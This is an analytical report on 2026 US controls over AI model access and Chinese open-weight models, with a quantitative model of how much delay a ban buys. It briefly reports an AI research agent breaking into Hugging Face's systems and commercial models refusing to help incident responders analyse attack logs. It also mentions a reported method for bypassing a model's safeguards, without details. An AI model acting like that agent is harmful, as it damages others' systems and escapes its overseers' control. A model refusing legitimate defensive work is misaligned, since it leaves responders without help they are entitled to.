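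According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Reddie reports that this information came from a researcher at Amazon. Anthropic replied that the technique had found only a few minor flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government allowed selected American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Fortune (2026) reported that the government relaxed the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access to Fable worldwide.

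The letter's legal basis was doubtful. It cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to every foreign national. It also treated a conversation with a model as an export of the model, though the user of a hosted model sees only its answers and BIS had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. A customer with employees in Canada sued. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) warned that the government's theory, if upheld, could apply to many other companies that serve foreigners over the internet.

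According to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner the weights would probably count as releasing technology. The government therefore has stronger legal authority over weights than over chat access, but less practical power to control them. Anthropic could switch off a hosted model the day it received a letter. If it had published Fable's weights at launch, the same letter would have shut down Anthropic's own service but left every downloaded copy running.

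The order, an American attempt to control closed models, also made Chinese open-weight models more attractive to other countries, because nobody can switch them off. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. It advises smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access to closed models and keep open-weight ones as a hedge.

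### The July 2026 debate and what followed

Parts of the Trump administration had tried to restrict Chinese open-weight models before K3 existed. Besides the liability rule for hosts, officials in 2025 considered Entity List designations, a security advisory to discourage American companies from using the models, and a rule based on the government's powers over technology supply chains. Colleagues who did not want regulation to stifle innovation blocked all four ideas. In June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Washington similarly waived sanctions on Pakistan in the 1980s.

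K3's launch on 16 July revived the argument over a ban. Axios reported four days later that support for one was growing, partly because some opponents had left the White House. David Sacks, an outside adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition.

Within the week the administration had found a way to support open weights while criticizing Moonshot. It praised ordinary distillation and condemned large-scale covert distillation as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" in cases of theft, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Because the offence was copying rather than publishing, a Chinese developer that trained a dangerous model entirely on its own could publish it without committing that offence.

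Companies lobbied against "premature restrictions" in a joint letter on 24 July. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). OpenAI had joined by the time Xinhua counted 32 signatories. The letter warned that restrictions would drive users to Chinese systems (Chow, 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). But officials were considering restrictions on the Chinese systems themselves, and the warning is a poor objection to those.

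Both camps had commercial reasons for their positions. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, so it gains when more people can run them, while closed developers lose customers to free alternatives. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposed mandatory safety tests, which, unlike the distillation complaint and the purchasing bills, would at least address what a model can do.

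The White House's August testing framework exempts open models and disclaims any restriction on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, told Axios that the voluntary framework was never the right tool for the Chinese models K3 and Qwen, and that officials were still negotiating limits on Chinese models separately. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared an oligopoly of closed AI companies more than Chinese competition.

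Zhou found that by mid-October the government had not put the Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation or banned their models in general. Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its own defences against distillation, and said that copiers could now extract 90–99% less of its models' reasoning. Sacks suggested that such defences made government action less urgent. In November Washington added the rule on rented chips, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* described Chinese developers as under pressure from the government and their American rivals. The chip rule and the defences against distillation affect how developers make their next models. When Zhou wrote, a private American company could still download and run K3, and in December a trade group was lobbying to keep such models available.

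### How much time a ban buys

If a ban by one country only delays the spread of a capability, its value depends on the length of the delay and on who has to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to calculate both. His model concerns a person who wants a capability that a developer has withheld, and who is waiting for an adequate substitute. The substitute could come from a foreign release, a leak, theft, distillation or independent development. Each route has a rate λ, the number of times a year it would produce a substitute on average. If the routes are independent and their rates constant, the rates add, and the expected wait in years is

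1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )

Suppose domestic developers would release an adequate substitute at a rate of 0.5 a year and foreign developers at a rate of 1.0. The combined rate is 1.5 a year, so the expected wait is 8 months. If the country bans domestic releases, only the foreign rate remains, and the expected wait rises by four months to 12. The chance that a substitute appears within a year falls from 78% to 63%.

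These rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on the foreign one:

| Foreign releases per year | Expected wait with no ban | Expected wait with a ban at home | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 months | 120 months | 100 months |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| 1.0 | 8 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| 2.0 | 4.8 months | 6 months | 1.2 months |

A unilateral ban therefore achieves a lot when hardly anyone else can supply the model, but very little when foreign developers publish often. Its effect also depends on which country imposes it. If the foreign government in the first example banned releases and the home government did not, the wait would rise from 8 months to 24. As long as Chinese developers publish most of the leading open-weight models, a ban by Beijing would delay the spread of these models more than the same ban by Washington.

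The calculation holds only if foreign developers do not react to the ban. If an American ban gave them new customers and their rate rose from 1.0 to 1.5, the ban would gain no time. If they had been relying on American open-weight models to build their own, their rate would fall and the ban would gain more than four months.

Commey focuses on who gets delayed. A foreign intelligence service or well-funded criminal group has more ways to find a substitute than a small hospital's security staff. He shows that restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an access advantage if and only if they find substitutes faster than defenders do. His illustrative rates for finding a substitute are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which means average waits of about 13 and 17 months. After a year, 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so an immediate release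 would have helped a larger share of defenders.

Defenders against a cyberattack can lack access to the AI models they need, as happened in July 2026. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI later identified one of its own internal research models as mainly responsible. The response team wanted to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. Commercial models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so the team ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. An American ban on using Chinese weights would have taken that option away. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, and the developer of a closed model could fix the problem by giving trusted responders a version that refuses less.

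Restriction may still be justified when attackers can find substitutes more easily than defenders. Many would-be attackers cannot get a substitute, so a release gives them the entire capability. The capability may also be much more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but a release still helps adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them as to defenders. Some losses are also permanent, because nobody can recall the weights or undo a pandemic.

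Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions: permanent controlled access, early access for chosen defenders followed by public release, immediate release with safeguards, and immediate release with almost none. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 44% of the combinations, early access for defenders in 31%, and permanent control in 18%. Permanent control's share rose from 2.5% where misuse by casual attackers was least harmful to 38% where it was most harmful. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend on the ranges chosen for the assumptions. With wider ranges, permanent control was best in 32% of combinations.

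Commey's other assumptions limit what a government can conclude from his model. He holds rates constant, which leaves out the steady fall in the cost of training. He treats routes as independent, although one stolen AI model or published method could help everybody at once. He also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, whereas a real attacker might manage with a slightly worse model. Independence is probably the least realistic of these assumptions for a national ban, because developers in different countries read the same papers and copy each other's models. Commey's model is more useful as a list of what officials should measure before they impose a ban. He says nobody has yet measured how long sophisticated attackers or ordinary defenders need to find a substitute.

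### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that governments should expect dangerous capabilities to spread. Because any given level of capability gets cheaper to reach every year, stopping its spread would require controlling more and more people's computing. She thinks this would become unworkable and authoritarian. But a capability usually appears in a few expensive models some time before it is widely available. Toner calls this interval an adaptation buffer, and wants governments to use it to strengthen society's defences.

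On this view, a ban that gains only four months can still be worthwhile if defenders use them. Commey's model gives the chance that they finish in time. If defenders with early access complete a protection at rate μ and attackers find a substitute at rate λ, the defenders finish first with probability

μ / (μ + λ)

Suppose a software repair takes six months on average, so μ is 2. In the earlier example, the home country's ban on releases cuts the attackers' rate from 1.5 to 1.0, which raises the defenders' chance of finishing first from 57% to 67%. If the protection is instead a biological defence that takes five years, μ is 0.2 and the ban raises the chance from 12% to 17%.

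So the buffer Toner describes may be too short to build the defences that matter most. Governments would have to start on new ventilation, vaccine factories and outbreak-detection networks before any model had the dangerous ability, when funding is hardest to get.

Toner could fairly answer that this is a reason to start sooner, since the ban alone would not protect anyone either. The US government has started on software. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects software flaws found with AI, checks them, and passes them to the government bodies and companies that run critical infrastructure. Commey notes that Gold Eagle has begun taking reports, but that the announcement included no figures on how quickly anyone repairs the flaws.
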